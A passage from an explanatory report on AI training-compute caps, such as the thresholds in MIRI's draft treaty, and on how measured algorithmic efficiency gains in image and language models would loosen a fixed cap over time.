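# Algorithmic efficiency across AI domains and a single training-compute cap

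## Compute caps and why better algorithms weaken them

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train any one AI model. Since about 2010, developers have made AI models more capable largely by training them with more computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that the amount used has grown about fourfold a year. The idea behind a cap is that if capability comes largely from computation, limiting computation also roughly limits capability.

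A fixed cap weakens over time because researchers keep finding training methods that reach the same capability with less computation. A model that once needed a run above the cap eventually fits under it. To keep the cap at the same level of capability, whoever sets it would have to lower it year by year, and would need to know how fast the methods improve. A cap on "AI training" covers every kind of model, but researchers have measured the pace of improvement mainly for language, image and game-playing models, and hardly at all for models of proteins, DNA and other scientific data.

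### Counting the operations in a training run

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts little by little as the model processes data. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, in the whole run. This differs from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. An NVIDIA A100, the AI chip Heim and Koessler use as their example, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

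For most language models, anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the total. These models are nearly all transformers, a type of neural network, and they take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains where the 6 comes from (Epoch AI is a research group that keeps a public database of AI models). When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. The training software then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation, another 4 FLOP.

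The rule suits "dense" models, which use every parameter outside the embedding tables on every token (*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, 2026). Many recent models instead use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and then only the active fraction counts. A model with more parameters can therefore take less compute to train. *UberWeb* (2026) estimates that training took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but only 13 billion active, and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the dense Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B has only 8 billion parameters, but its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

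Apertus, an open language model from a group of Swiss universities, makes a good worked case because its developers published nearly everything about it. The larger version is a dense transformer with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, counted the operations in detail and got 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about 7% more. The hardware used provides a check on this figure. The run took about 6 million GPU-hours. If each GPU ran at 990 trillion operations a second, the rated speed of NVIDIA's H100 chip, the hardware could have performed at most 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% of the maximum as the usual range for large runs. The developers' figure is 32%.

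When the facts are public, the estimate is accurate to within a few per cent. When developers keep them secret, it can be very poor. Epoch AI gives its most speculative entries, including GPT-4, an uncertainty of about 31 times in either direction. People can also disagree about what to count. Developers usually follow the main phase, pre-training, with further training known as post-training. This now includes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts at a task, which also takes computation, and learns from how they score. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually used around 1% as much computation.

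### Why a cap counts operations and not capabilities

A cap on training compute is an indirect way to limit what AI models can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that advocates a halt to the development of superintelligence, would rather limit capabilities directly. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that people learn what a model can do only after training it, which is too late if the model is sufficiently dangerous. Training compute can be known earlier, because a developer has to choose the size of the model and the amount of data before starting, and with millions of dollars at stake it will have used them to calculate the compute.

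The other attraction of a compute cap is that outsiders can check compliance. Large runs need many specialised chips in one place, and Heim and Koessler point out that a company renting out chips can see how much computation a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Such checks are still mostly hypothetical. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators in the EU, the US and the UK all rely on self-reported figures from developers, and none has an independent technical way to verify them.

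Training compute is a convenient measure, but it is only loosely connected to danger. As Heim and Koessler describe it, more compute tends to mean lower prediction error, which tends to mean more capability, which tends to mean more risk. Each link is imperfect, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a full draft treaty centred on a compute cap, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty is a useful running example because its numbers are specific enough to calculate with.

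The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit its code, data and a compute estimate in advance, obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and use only techniques from an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Post-training has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, mainly to stop people from substantially upgrading powerful models that are already in circulation.

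These thresholds are low. The larger Apertus model would exceed the ban threshold nearly sevenfold. Qwen3-8B would also exceed it, while the smaller Qwen3-4B, at 8.6 × 10^23, would fall just under it. MIRI estimates that a run at the limit costs around a million dollars.

A second rule backs up the first by requiring any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. At full rated speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Real runs achieve 30–50% of that speed, so reaching 10^24 would take four to nearly seven years. MIRI concedes that clusters as small as 16 chips probably cannot be monitored reliably.

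The definition of AI matters most for other domains. Scher and colleagues count any computing system as AI if its tasks call for thinking, planning or learning, or for acting in the physical, social or digital world. Chess programs, weather models and models of protein sequences all learn, so the same thresholds apply to them unless the agreement's technical body grants an exemption. The drafters admit that the wording may be too broad and would like to leave out obviously safe software such as spellcheckers. But they insist that the definition "must cover more than just LLMs" (large language models), because a narrower one would encourage developers to pursue superintelligence through some other kind of AI.

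The technical body can change the thresholds, but any member of the Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, can veto a change. If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can change them immediately for thirty days, after which the Council has to approve. The technical body can also test newly trained models to see whether the thresholds still make sense, and a review conference meets every three years. No article in the draft requires the cap to fall by a set factor each year or names a measurement that would trigger a cut. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, has the same three thresholds and also leaves updates to the technical body's judgement. Scher and colleagues kept the main limits of 10^24 and 10^22 in the 2026 conference version of their paper.

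One reason for the omission may be that the draft restricts research that would greatly reduce the compute needed to train general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks. If the restriction worked perfectly, the cap would hardly need to fall. The drafters don't expect it to, and they want the technical body to watch for progress that happens anyway. They also explicitly permit and encourage research on specific applications, such as drug discovery. Training methods for narrow biological models, which each do one kind of task, could therefore keep improving under the draft while those for language models barely improved.

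### How a fixed cap loosens

Scher and colleagues use the rate of progress from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, in which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. MIRI adds that more recent data suggest a much faster trend.

Even if methods improve by a factor of 3 a year, a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP soon permits much stronger models. DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese language model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the proposed limit. A developer could match it with a legal run about 15 months later. After two years, a run at the limit could produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the methods available when the cap was agreed. After five years, that figure would be 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 243 times the cap.

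Progress is also uneven from year to year. The same study estimates that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. After any such jump, a schedule for lowering the cap would be wrong for a while, even if its average rate were well chosen. This is a decent argument for leaving emergency powers with a technical body, but a weaker one against having a schedule at all, because without a schedule every routine cut needs a new decision that either of two rival governments can block.

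### Halving times and annual factors

Researchers report the speed of progress in two ways, and comparing them takes a small conversion. Some give a halving time, h: the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half. Others give an annual efficiency factor, g: the factor by which the compute needed falls in a year. A year contains 12/h halvings, and each one divides the requirement by 2, so

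g = 2^(12/h)

and, in the other direction, h = 12 / log₂ g. A halving time of 8.4 months gives 2^1.43, or about 2.7. The factor of 3 in the MIRI argument corresponds to a halving time of about 7.6 months.

Suppose the cap starts at C and the authority divides it by a decline rate d every year. After t years, a developer may use C / d^t. Because methods have improved, that allowance is equivalent to C × (g/d)^t with the methods of the starting date. A fixed cap has d = 1 and effectively loosens by a factor of g each year. If d equals g, the capability allowed under the cap stays constant. If d is larger than g, the cap tightens, and developers lose access to capabilities that were legal when the agreement began.

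The table shows what a level cap requires at several speeds of progress, starting from 10^24 FLOP.

| Halving time (months) | Annual efficiency factor | Cap after three years (FLOP) | Years until the cap reaches 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 | 3.0 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 |
| 8.4 | 2.7 | 5.1 × 10^22 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.1 × 10^23 | 8.9 |
| 24 | 1.4 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 13.3 |

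In the last column, halving times of 8 and 16 months give results more than four years apart. There may also be a limit to how far the thresholds can practically be lowered. If the monitoring threshold fell in step with the ban, by a factor of 3 a year, it would reach 10^20 FLOP after the same 4.2 years, and a single H100 at full speed can do that much in a little over a day. Scher and colleagues worry that if progress continues, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become capable of dangerous training, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those computers.

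Heim and Koessler agree that lowering a threshold as fast as algorithmic efficiency improves keeps it tied to a given level of capability. They treat that pace as an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, because risk also depends on other things. Society may get better at coping with models at that level, or defenders may gain more from AI than attackers do. A lower threshold also brings more small companies and university groups under the rules.

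All of this assumes that g is the same in every domain. The figure of 3 comes from language models, and an agreement covering every kind of AI would apply it to chess programs and protein models without evidence that they improve at the same speed. It is unclear which domain's g should set the decline rate. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) puts the training of ESM2-150M, a small protein language model, at roughly 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the MIRI draft would begin monitoring. If models of that size can be dangerous, a starting threshold of 10^24 FLOP may also be too high for their domain, however fast it falls.

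## How efficiency gains are measured, and what image models show

Image recognition was the first domain in which researchers carefully measured algorithmic efficiency, largely because it had a good shared test. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled pictures. From 2010, a yearly contest used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories. Every group trained on the same pictures, and the organisers scored every entry on the same test set. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winner's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers ended the classification contest. These are top-5 error rates, meaning that the program names five categories for each picture and fails only if none is right. Top-1 accuracy, a stricter measure, allows a single guess.

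Error rates fell both because algorithms improved and because developers used more compute. Two pairs of researchers separated these effects in different ways. One found that the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months, and the other found that it halved every nine. After three years, a compute cap lowered at the slower rate would be more than three times as high as one lowered at the faster rate.

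### The cheapest run that reaches a fixed target

Researchers using the fixed-performance method take a level of performance that an old system reached and look, in later years, for the training run that reaches it with the least compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied the method at OpenAI in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest and set off the present wave of interest in neural networks. Their copy of AlexNet had a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. They then trained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to match that accuracy.

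For a network that classifies images, the count is

training compute ≈ 3 × FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs

An epoch is one pass through the training set, here 1.28 million images. The 3 has the same origin as the 6 in the rule for language models. AlexNet uses 0.77 billion FLOP per image and trained for 90 epochs:

3 × (7.7 × 10^8) × (1.28 × 10^6) × 90 = 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP

Hernandez and Brown give AlexNet's training compute as 3.1 teraflop/s-days. One teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^16 FLOP. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 could match AlexNet with 0.069 teraflop/s-days, 44 times less. The table lists the networks that held the efficiency record along the way, with dates from OpenAI's summary of the work.

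| Network | Date | FLOP per image (billions) | Epochs needed | Training compute (FLOP) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 0.77 | 90 | 2.7 × 10^17 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 2.00 | 8 | 6.1 × 10^16 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.57 | 11 | 2.4 × 10^16 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.14 | 24 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.14 | 20 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 25 |
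| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 0.39 | 4 | 6.0 × 10^15 | 44 |

A 44-fold fall is log₂ 44, or about 5.5 halvings. The first and last dates are 84 months apart, so each halving took about 15.4 months. Hernandez and Brown give 16 months, and the annual efficiency factor rounds to 1.7 with either figure.

Progress was uneven. GoogLeNet's record for matching AlexNet's accuracy with the least training compute stood for 31 months, until MobileNet broke it. Less than three months later, ShuffleNet nearly halved MobileNet's figure. Many well-known networks never held the record. VGG-11, for example, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed 3.7 × 10^17 FLOP to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

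Hernandez and Brown credit several ideas for the gains. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network so that it trains stably, had cut the operations needed for one earlier target by a factor of 14. They also credit residual connections, which let signals skip layers, and sparser networks, which leave out many of the connections between units. Choosing a suitable size helped too. Shrinking a large network called ResNet-50 cut the training compute needed to reach AlexNet's level by a factor of 2.1. EfficientNet, whose designers let software search for a good structure, improved on ShuffleNet v2 by a factor of 1.8. These attributions are partly guesswork, since Hernandez and Brown ran only a few experiments that removed one idea at a time, and the gains may not simply multiply.

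The total also depends on choices that look minor. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold and the halving time about 17 months. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, had a bigger effect. When Hernandez and Brown lowered it smoothly for the newer networks instead of in sudden drops, measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold, and a fourfold rise equals two of the five and a half halvings.

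OpenAI's researchers repeated the measurement for a harder target, ResNet-50's 92.9% top-5 accuracy. They report that the compute needed fell tenfold in about four years, with a halving time of 17 months. They were surprised that this was so close to the 16 months for AlexNet-level accuracy, because they had expected the rate to depend heavily on the target. But this result is much less well supported than the AlexNet one. They describe the check as shallow, and its numbers are inconsistent. OpenAI's table lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for its successor, a 23-fold fall that would imply a halving time of about a year.

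The method counts only the compute used in the final training run. It leaves out the many trial runs behind a network like EfficientNet, so it understates how much compute the research took. The final run is still the right thing to count for a cap that applies to each run separately.

### One statistical model for many systems

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, trained nothing themselves. They collected published results for about a hundred networks, recording the year, the training compute, the number of training images and the top-1 accuracy of each. They then fitted a single formula to all of them:

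accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a₀ + a₁ × (year − 2012) + a₂ × ln(compute)

D = b₀ + b₁ × (year − 2012) + b₂ × ln(images)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Accuracy therefore comes close to 100% only when both the compute term and the data term are large. Under this formula, error falls roughly as a power of compute and of data, as in the scaling laws that researchers have found for many kinds of model.

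Doubling the compute adds a₂ × ln 2 to C, and a year of better algorithms adds a₁. The halving time is therefore ln 2 × a₂ / a₁ years, the time better algorithms take to add as much as one doubling of compute. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a₁ at 0.159 and a₂ at 0.154, which gives 0.67 years, or about eight months. To test how much this estimate depends on which networks are in the dataset, they refitted the formula to 100 random resamplings of it. The average was 8.95 months, which people usually quote as nine.

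The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months, which corresponds to an annual efficiency factor of about 10 at the fast end and 1.4 at the slow end. That range is too wide to set a schedule for lowering a cap. A cap of 10^24 FLOP, lowered for three years to match efficiency gains, would end at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP at the slow end and 9 × 10^20 FLOP at the fast end.

Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu did the work, uses the same fit to attribute about 45% of the progress in image classification to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. Better algorithms mostly reduced the compute a network needs. Their effect on how much data it needs, measured by the coefficient b₁, was too small to distinguish from zero.

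This last result may reflect the dataset as much as the technology. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a LessWrong discussion of the study, one of the study's authors explains that more than half of the networks used the same training images, so there was little variation from which to estimate the effect of data. The formula also assumes a constant pace of improvement from 2012 onwards, because there were too few early networks to estimate each year separately. It also treats every laboratory as having equally good algorithms in any given year, which is untrue.

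### Why the results differ by nearly a factor of two

Sixteen months is well within the interval of 4 to 25 months, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Erdil and Besiroglu still think the faster figure is more accurate, mainly because of the choice of target. An easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because an old method can reach it with slightly more compute. If the target is hard, the old method may need an impractical amount of compute or never reach it, so almost all the gain counts as algorithmic. Their fitted model gives halving times of 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60%, 6.7 months for 80% and 0.67 months for 88%.

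These figures show how poorly the method works near the limit of what current systems can do, but they don't explain the gap between nine and 16 months. At AlexNet's top-1 accuracy of around 63%, the fitted model still gives a halving time of less than eight months, half of what Hernandez and Brown measured at the same level.

A better explanation is that the studies measured the newer networks at different points in training. Hernandez and Brown stopped each one as soon as it matched AlexNet, well short of the accuracy its designers had tuned it to reach by the end of training. Only AlexNet was measured at its intended accuracy, and Hernandez and Brown accept that this makes their estimate too low. Erdil and Besiroglu instead took every network at its published size and training length, and used a fitted curve to infer what an older method would have needed. This avoids that bias, but the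 result depends on the curve having the right shape. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the same trade-off in more recent work. Drawing a line through the runs that used the least compute leaves only a few data points, while a statistical model can go wrong if it assumes the wrong relationship.

The studies also handle data differently. Hernandez and Brown kept the training set fixed, so they measured only compute savings on the same 1.28 million images. Erdil and Besiroglu included networks trained on far larger datasets, so their fit had to separate the benefit of more images from that of better algorithms.

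They excluded networks whose structure came from automated search, which would rule out EfficientNet. This makes little difference to the halving time, which would be 15.7 months if the record table ended with ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain in June 2018.

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that Hernandez and Brown's copies of old networks benefited from modern software libraries, and that this hid part of the progress. This reason is harder to accept, because faster libraries make a run quicker without reducing the number of operations. They should affect a FLOP count only where someone estimated it from hours of hardware use, as Erdil and Besiroglu may sometimes have done.

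A reasonable estimate for setting a cap is that algorithmic efficiency in image recognition improved by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 per year until about 2022, though the data are consistent with a much wider range.

### Compute, examples, dollars, hours and inference

Researchers report efficiency gains in several units, and the rate of improvement in one is a poor guide to the rate in another. For a compute cap, the relevant rate is the one for training FLOP.

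The number of training examples is the measure most easily confused with training compute, but the two can move in opposite directions. GoogLeNet needed eight passes through ImageNet to match AlexNet, while ShuffleNet needed 24, which made its sample efficiency three times worse. Yet ShuffleNet used so little compute on each image that its total training compute was almost five times lower than GoogLeNet's. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) nevertheless puts the 44-fold fall in compute for images directly beside a finding that game-playing systems need half as many training examples every 5 to 20 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the study behind the factor of 3 in the MIRI draft, labels such game results as sample efficiency.

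The dollar cost of training can fall much faster than the number of operations it takes. Entrants in the DAWNBench contest tried to train a network to ResNet-50's accuracy as cheaply as possible. Hernandez and Brown report that the cost dropped from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. By their count, the FLOP needed for the same accuracy fell only tenfold in four years. The drop in cost also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud services and programmers who kept the chips busier. A country that set its cap's rate of decline from the drop in dollar cost would tighten the cap far too quickly.

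Training time depends on the hardware, so the AlgoPerf benchmark requires all entrants to use the same machine and lets them change only the training algorithm. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report that the winner of the first contest trained about 28% faster than the baseline, averaged over eight tasks. On one ImageNet task, the winner used 43% of the time allowed, compared with 91% for the baseline. On the other ImageNet task, which used ResNet-50, only one entry reached the target reliably.

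Even on identical machines, an algorithm's measured speed depends on whether one counts time or training steps. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, rescored the latest entries by steps instead of time. Some algorithms, including one version of a popular method called Muon, scored slightly better because they make more progress per step but take longer over each one.

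For image models, the compute needed for inference, or running a finished model, fell about as fast as training compute. After five years, ShuffleNet could match AlexNet with 18 times fewer operations per image, a halving time of 15 months. Elsewhere the two rates differ more. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites falls in the price of running language models at a fixed level of performance by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, and an estimate that algorithms account for a factor of only about 3 a year. Some of the difference comes from developers training a small model for longer so that it will be cheaper to run, which makes inference more efficient but increases training compute.

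### Measurements since 2022

There seems to be no newer yearly rate for image recognition. In October 2026, Tadepalli pooled estimates of efficiency progress, and the only vision figure was Erdil and Besiroglu's nine months. The AlgoPerf results are recent, but each round compares algorithms at one point in time. The two rounds don't form a trend because the organisers moved from eight older chips to four newer ones between them and reset the time limits.

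Other recent figures compare methods with one another. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025) puts two established ways of learning from unlabelled pictures at 2.1 × 10^20 and 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP for roughly 80% accuracy on ImageNet. It estimates that a network that learns by predicting one pixel after another would need about 10^24 FLOP to do as well, more than a thousand times as much. All three methods are available today, and the one under new investigation needs the most compute, so a developer under a cap would choose one of the other two.

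Much recent work on image generation aims to reduce training compute, and the reported gains are large. Researchers usually score generators by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. The common baselines are DiT and SiT, two transformers that gradually turn random noise into pictures. *MPDiT* (2026) reports an FID of 2.05, equal to SiT's best, with 8.8% of the training compute, or about 11 times less. *Representation Entanglement for Generation* (2025) reports an FID of 5.0 after 200,000 training steps, compared with 8.3 for SiT after 7 million. *Semantic State Reading for Joint Image-Semantic Diffusion Transformers* (2026) lists another method with an FID of 4.6 after 200,000 steps.

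Nobody seems to have turned such comparisons into a yearly rate for image or video generation. Doing so would require care, because most of the comparisons count training steps, and a step on a small network takes less compute than a step on a large one. *Speedrunning ImageNet Diffusion* (Bhanded, 2025) combined several techniques to reach an FID of 3.49 with a 140-million-parameter network, comparable to networks nearly five times its size that trained for much longer. Counting only the steps would miss much of that reduction in compute.

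The baseline is also easy to beat by a large factor, because SiT improves slowly late in training. Its FID falls from 17.2 after 400,000 steps to 8.3 after 7 million, so beating its final score looks more impressive than beating an earlier one. The score also depends on how the images are generated. The same fully trained SiT scores 8.3 without guidance, a technique that steers each image more strongly towards its category during generation, and 2.05 with it. A fixed FID target would therefore have to specify whether guidance is used.

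Some of the savings also rely on uncounted compute. A popular technique trains the generator to imitate the internal features of an already trained image model, but the total leaves out the compute used to train that model. *Self-transcendence* (2026) examines whether generators need this outside help, and reports an FID of 1.25 after 400 epochs, against SiT's 2.05 after 1,400. Epoch AI notes the same omission when developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Under a cap, this omission would be a loophole, because a run below the limit could draw on a model whose training exceeded it.

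### Whether the rates carry over

Hernandez and Brown had only a few data points on a few tasks, and they called it an open question how far the trend applies elsewhere. All their tasks had attracted heavy investment, and experts agreed that all had seen a lot of progress. Hernandez and Brown expected similar rates on other tasks of that kind. The rates varied even within this group, with faster gains over shorter periods in translation, Go and Dota 2. On other tasks, such as certain kinds of reasoning, they thought the same techniques might bring only small gains.

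Older research on algorithms gives some support to this caution. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a survey of 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 papers, which found that around half of all algorithm families had improved little or not at all. The other half typically improved at least as fast as computer hardware. Anyone who looks only at famous successes will therefore overestimate the average rate of improvement.

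Even on ImageNet, some of the measured algorithmic progress may be skill at that particular test. In the LessWrong discussion, the study's author calls ImageNet a poor benchmark, which they used only because old networks have no scores on better ones. For instance, training networks to resist deliberately altered pictures lowers their accuracy on ImageNet but helps them adapt to other image tasks. The author also advises against using the estimate of roughly one doubling a year to forecast when much more general AI will arrive.

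A rate measured on small training runs may also be wrong for large ones if efficiency gains grow or shrink with the size of the run, a possibility researchers have tested in language models. AlexNet's training run used about 1/37,000 of the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft would begin monitoring.

A cap might also change the rate of algorithmic progress it is supposed to track. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that banning very large runs would hardly slow this progress, because researchers develop new methods in many small experiments. Another replied that better algorithms come from growing compute, which lets researchers try more ideas and find out which ones work. The first argument seems stronger if the cap leaves small experiments alone, but the benefits of some techniques appear only at scale. The image studies can't settle this, because all their data come from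 years without a compute cap.

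## Language models: fast measured gains that depend on scale

Most later work on language models uses *Algorithmic progress in language models* as its baseline, and the MIRI draft's factor of 3 comes from the same paper. The paper draws on results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, 231 of which were reported in enough detail to use. The results are the models' losses on three standard collections of text, two of them from Wikipedia. Loss measures how badly a model predicts each next token.

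The researchers fitted one formula to all the results, as Erdil and Besiroglu had done for images. It builds on a known scaling law:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. In the formula, better algorithms multiply N and D by factors that grow by a constant percentage each year, so a newer model behaves like an older one with more parameters and data. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, the annual efficiency factor is the product of the two yearly growth factors.

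The estimated halving time is 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rounds this range to 2–6. Epoch AI now gives a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64 for the same study, based on updated data.

The study's best-known figure, a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, is an extrapolation. No two models in the data differ in efficiency by even 10,000-fold. A halving time of 8.4 months gives only about 7,400-fold in nine years, and the larger figure relies on a somewhat faster average rate across ten versions of the formula. The researchers also warned that recent methods might bring little or no benefit in very small training runs.

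Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer could match a 2014 system at translating English into French with 61 times less compute. That is equivalent to a 3.9-fold efficiency gain each year, or halving the required compute every six months. But the estimate rests on only two systems, and the transformer was invented in the three years between them, so it is weak evidence about progress in an ordinary three-year period.

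### Selection bias in the fitted rate

Like the formula for images, the one behind the 8.4-month figure ignores differences between developers' algorithms in any one year. But developers know how good their own methods are when they choose how much data to use, and *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, some of the gains from their methods are attributed to data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If good methods let developers use less data, the fit underestimates the value of data and overestimates algorithmic progress.

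Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study overestimates the rate of progress. The exponent β measures how much extra data helps. Experiments that kept the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, while the study's fit gives about 0.04. The study calculates the rate of progress in data efficiency by dividing another coefficient by β, so if its β is too low by this much, that rate is about nine times too high. If the overall rate of progress needed the same correction, the halving time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years, and the annual efficiency factor would drop from 2.7 to 1.1.

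That correction is probably too large. Whitfill calls it a first pass, since the two estimates of β could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 study attributes the gap to the sizes of the models in its data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether the developers with better methods used more data or less. More results of the same kind would not remove the problem, so Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers set the compute or the algorithm themselves.

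### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran such experiments and tried to rebuild the 22,000-fold gain from its parts. They began with ablations, which means taking one improvement out of a modern system and measuring how much more compute it then needs to reach the same loss. They did this on a small transformer with five kinds of component:

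- the activation function, a simple rule that each unit applies to its input
- the way the network represents word order
- normalisation, also used in image networks
- the schedule for lowering the learning rate
- the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters

Most of these changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2, and different learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. The comparison system was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and was the standard kind of language model before the transformer. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them predicted that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured advantage was only 7.9 times. Anyone who combines separately published improvements will therefore overestimate the total.

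Some innovations were too hard to test this way, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. They credit mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, with a factor of about 2. They credit better training data with a factor of perhaps 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens with about 1.6. These gains bring the total to about 76-fold, which is still short of the 22,000-fold figure by a factor of roughly 290.

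### Gains that grow with compute

Most of the missing gain may come from innovations that save a larger share of compute in larger runs. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the usual single multiplier with a function, f(C). If the old algorithm reaches some loss with compute C, the new one reaches it with C / f(C). An innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale if f is constant, and its gain is scale-dependent if f rises with C.

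They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, on the same web text. In both families the loss, after subtracting an unavoidable 1.9, fell as a power of compute: C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for modern transformers. Setting the two curves equal gives

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

so the transformer's advantage roughly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. The measurements show the same pattern. To reach a loss of 3.4 above the unavoidable part, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. For a loss of 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. Extended to the size of training runs in 2017, the curves give a 77-fold advantage.

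The other changes, by contrast, save about the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. When Gundlach and colleagues put four components of the modern transformer back to roughly their 2017 form, its loss fell as C^−0.089, nearly as steeply as the unmodified model's. Two different optimisers also gave almost parallel curves.

A second scale-dependent gain came from correcting how developers divide a compute budget between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any increase in compute (C) into parameters, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that the two should grow about equally. The rules agree fairly well for small models but diverge for large ones. Using the published formulas, Gundlach and colleagues calculated a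 3.7-fold compute saving at 2023 compute levels. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a two- to fourfold saving for the largest models. Both figures assume that developers followed the 2020 advice, and for many models outsiders don't know whether they did.

For a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, the pieces multiply as follows:

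| Change | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to an early transformer | 352 |
| Better split between parameters and data | 3.7 |
| All innovations that save the same at every size | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

Because the gains multiply, each one's share is calculated from logarithms. On that measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, and the switch to the transformer alone accounts for 72%. The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, untested innovations or errors in the curves could explain the gap.

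At 10^16 FLOP, which an A100 can perform in about half a minute, the same calculation gives a gain of perhaps 20-fold over the whole period. Chips improved more, by about 32-fold in ten years if they followed Moore's law.

### One history, several rates

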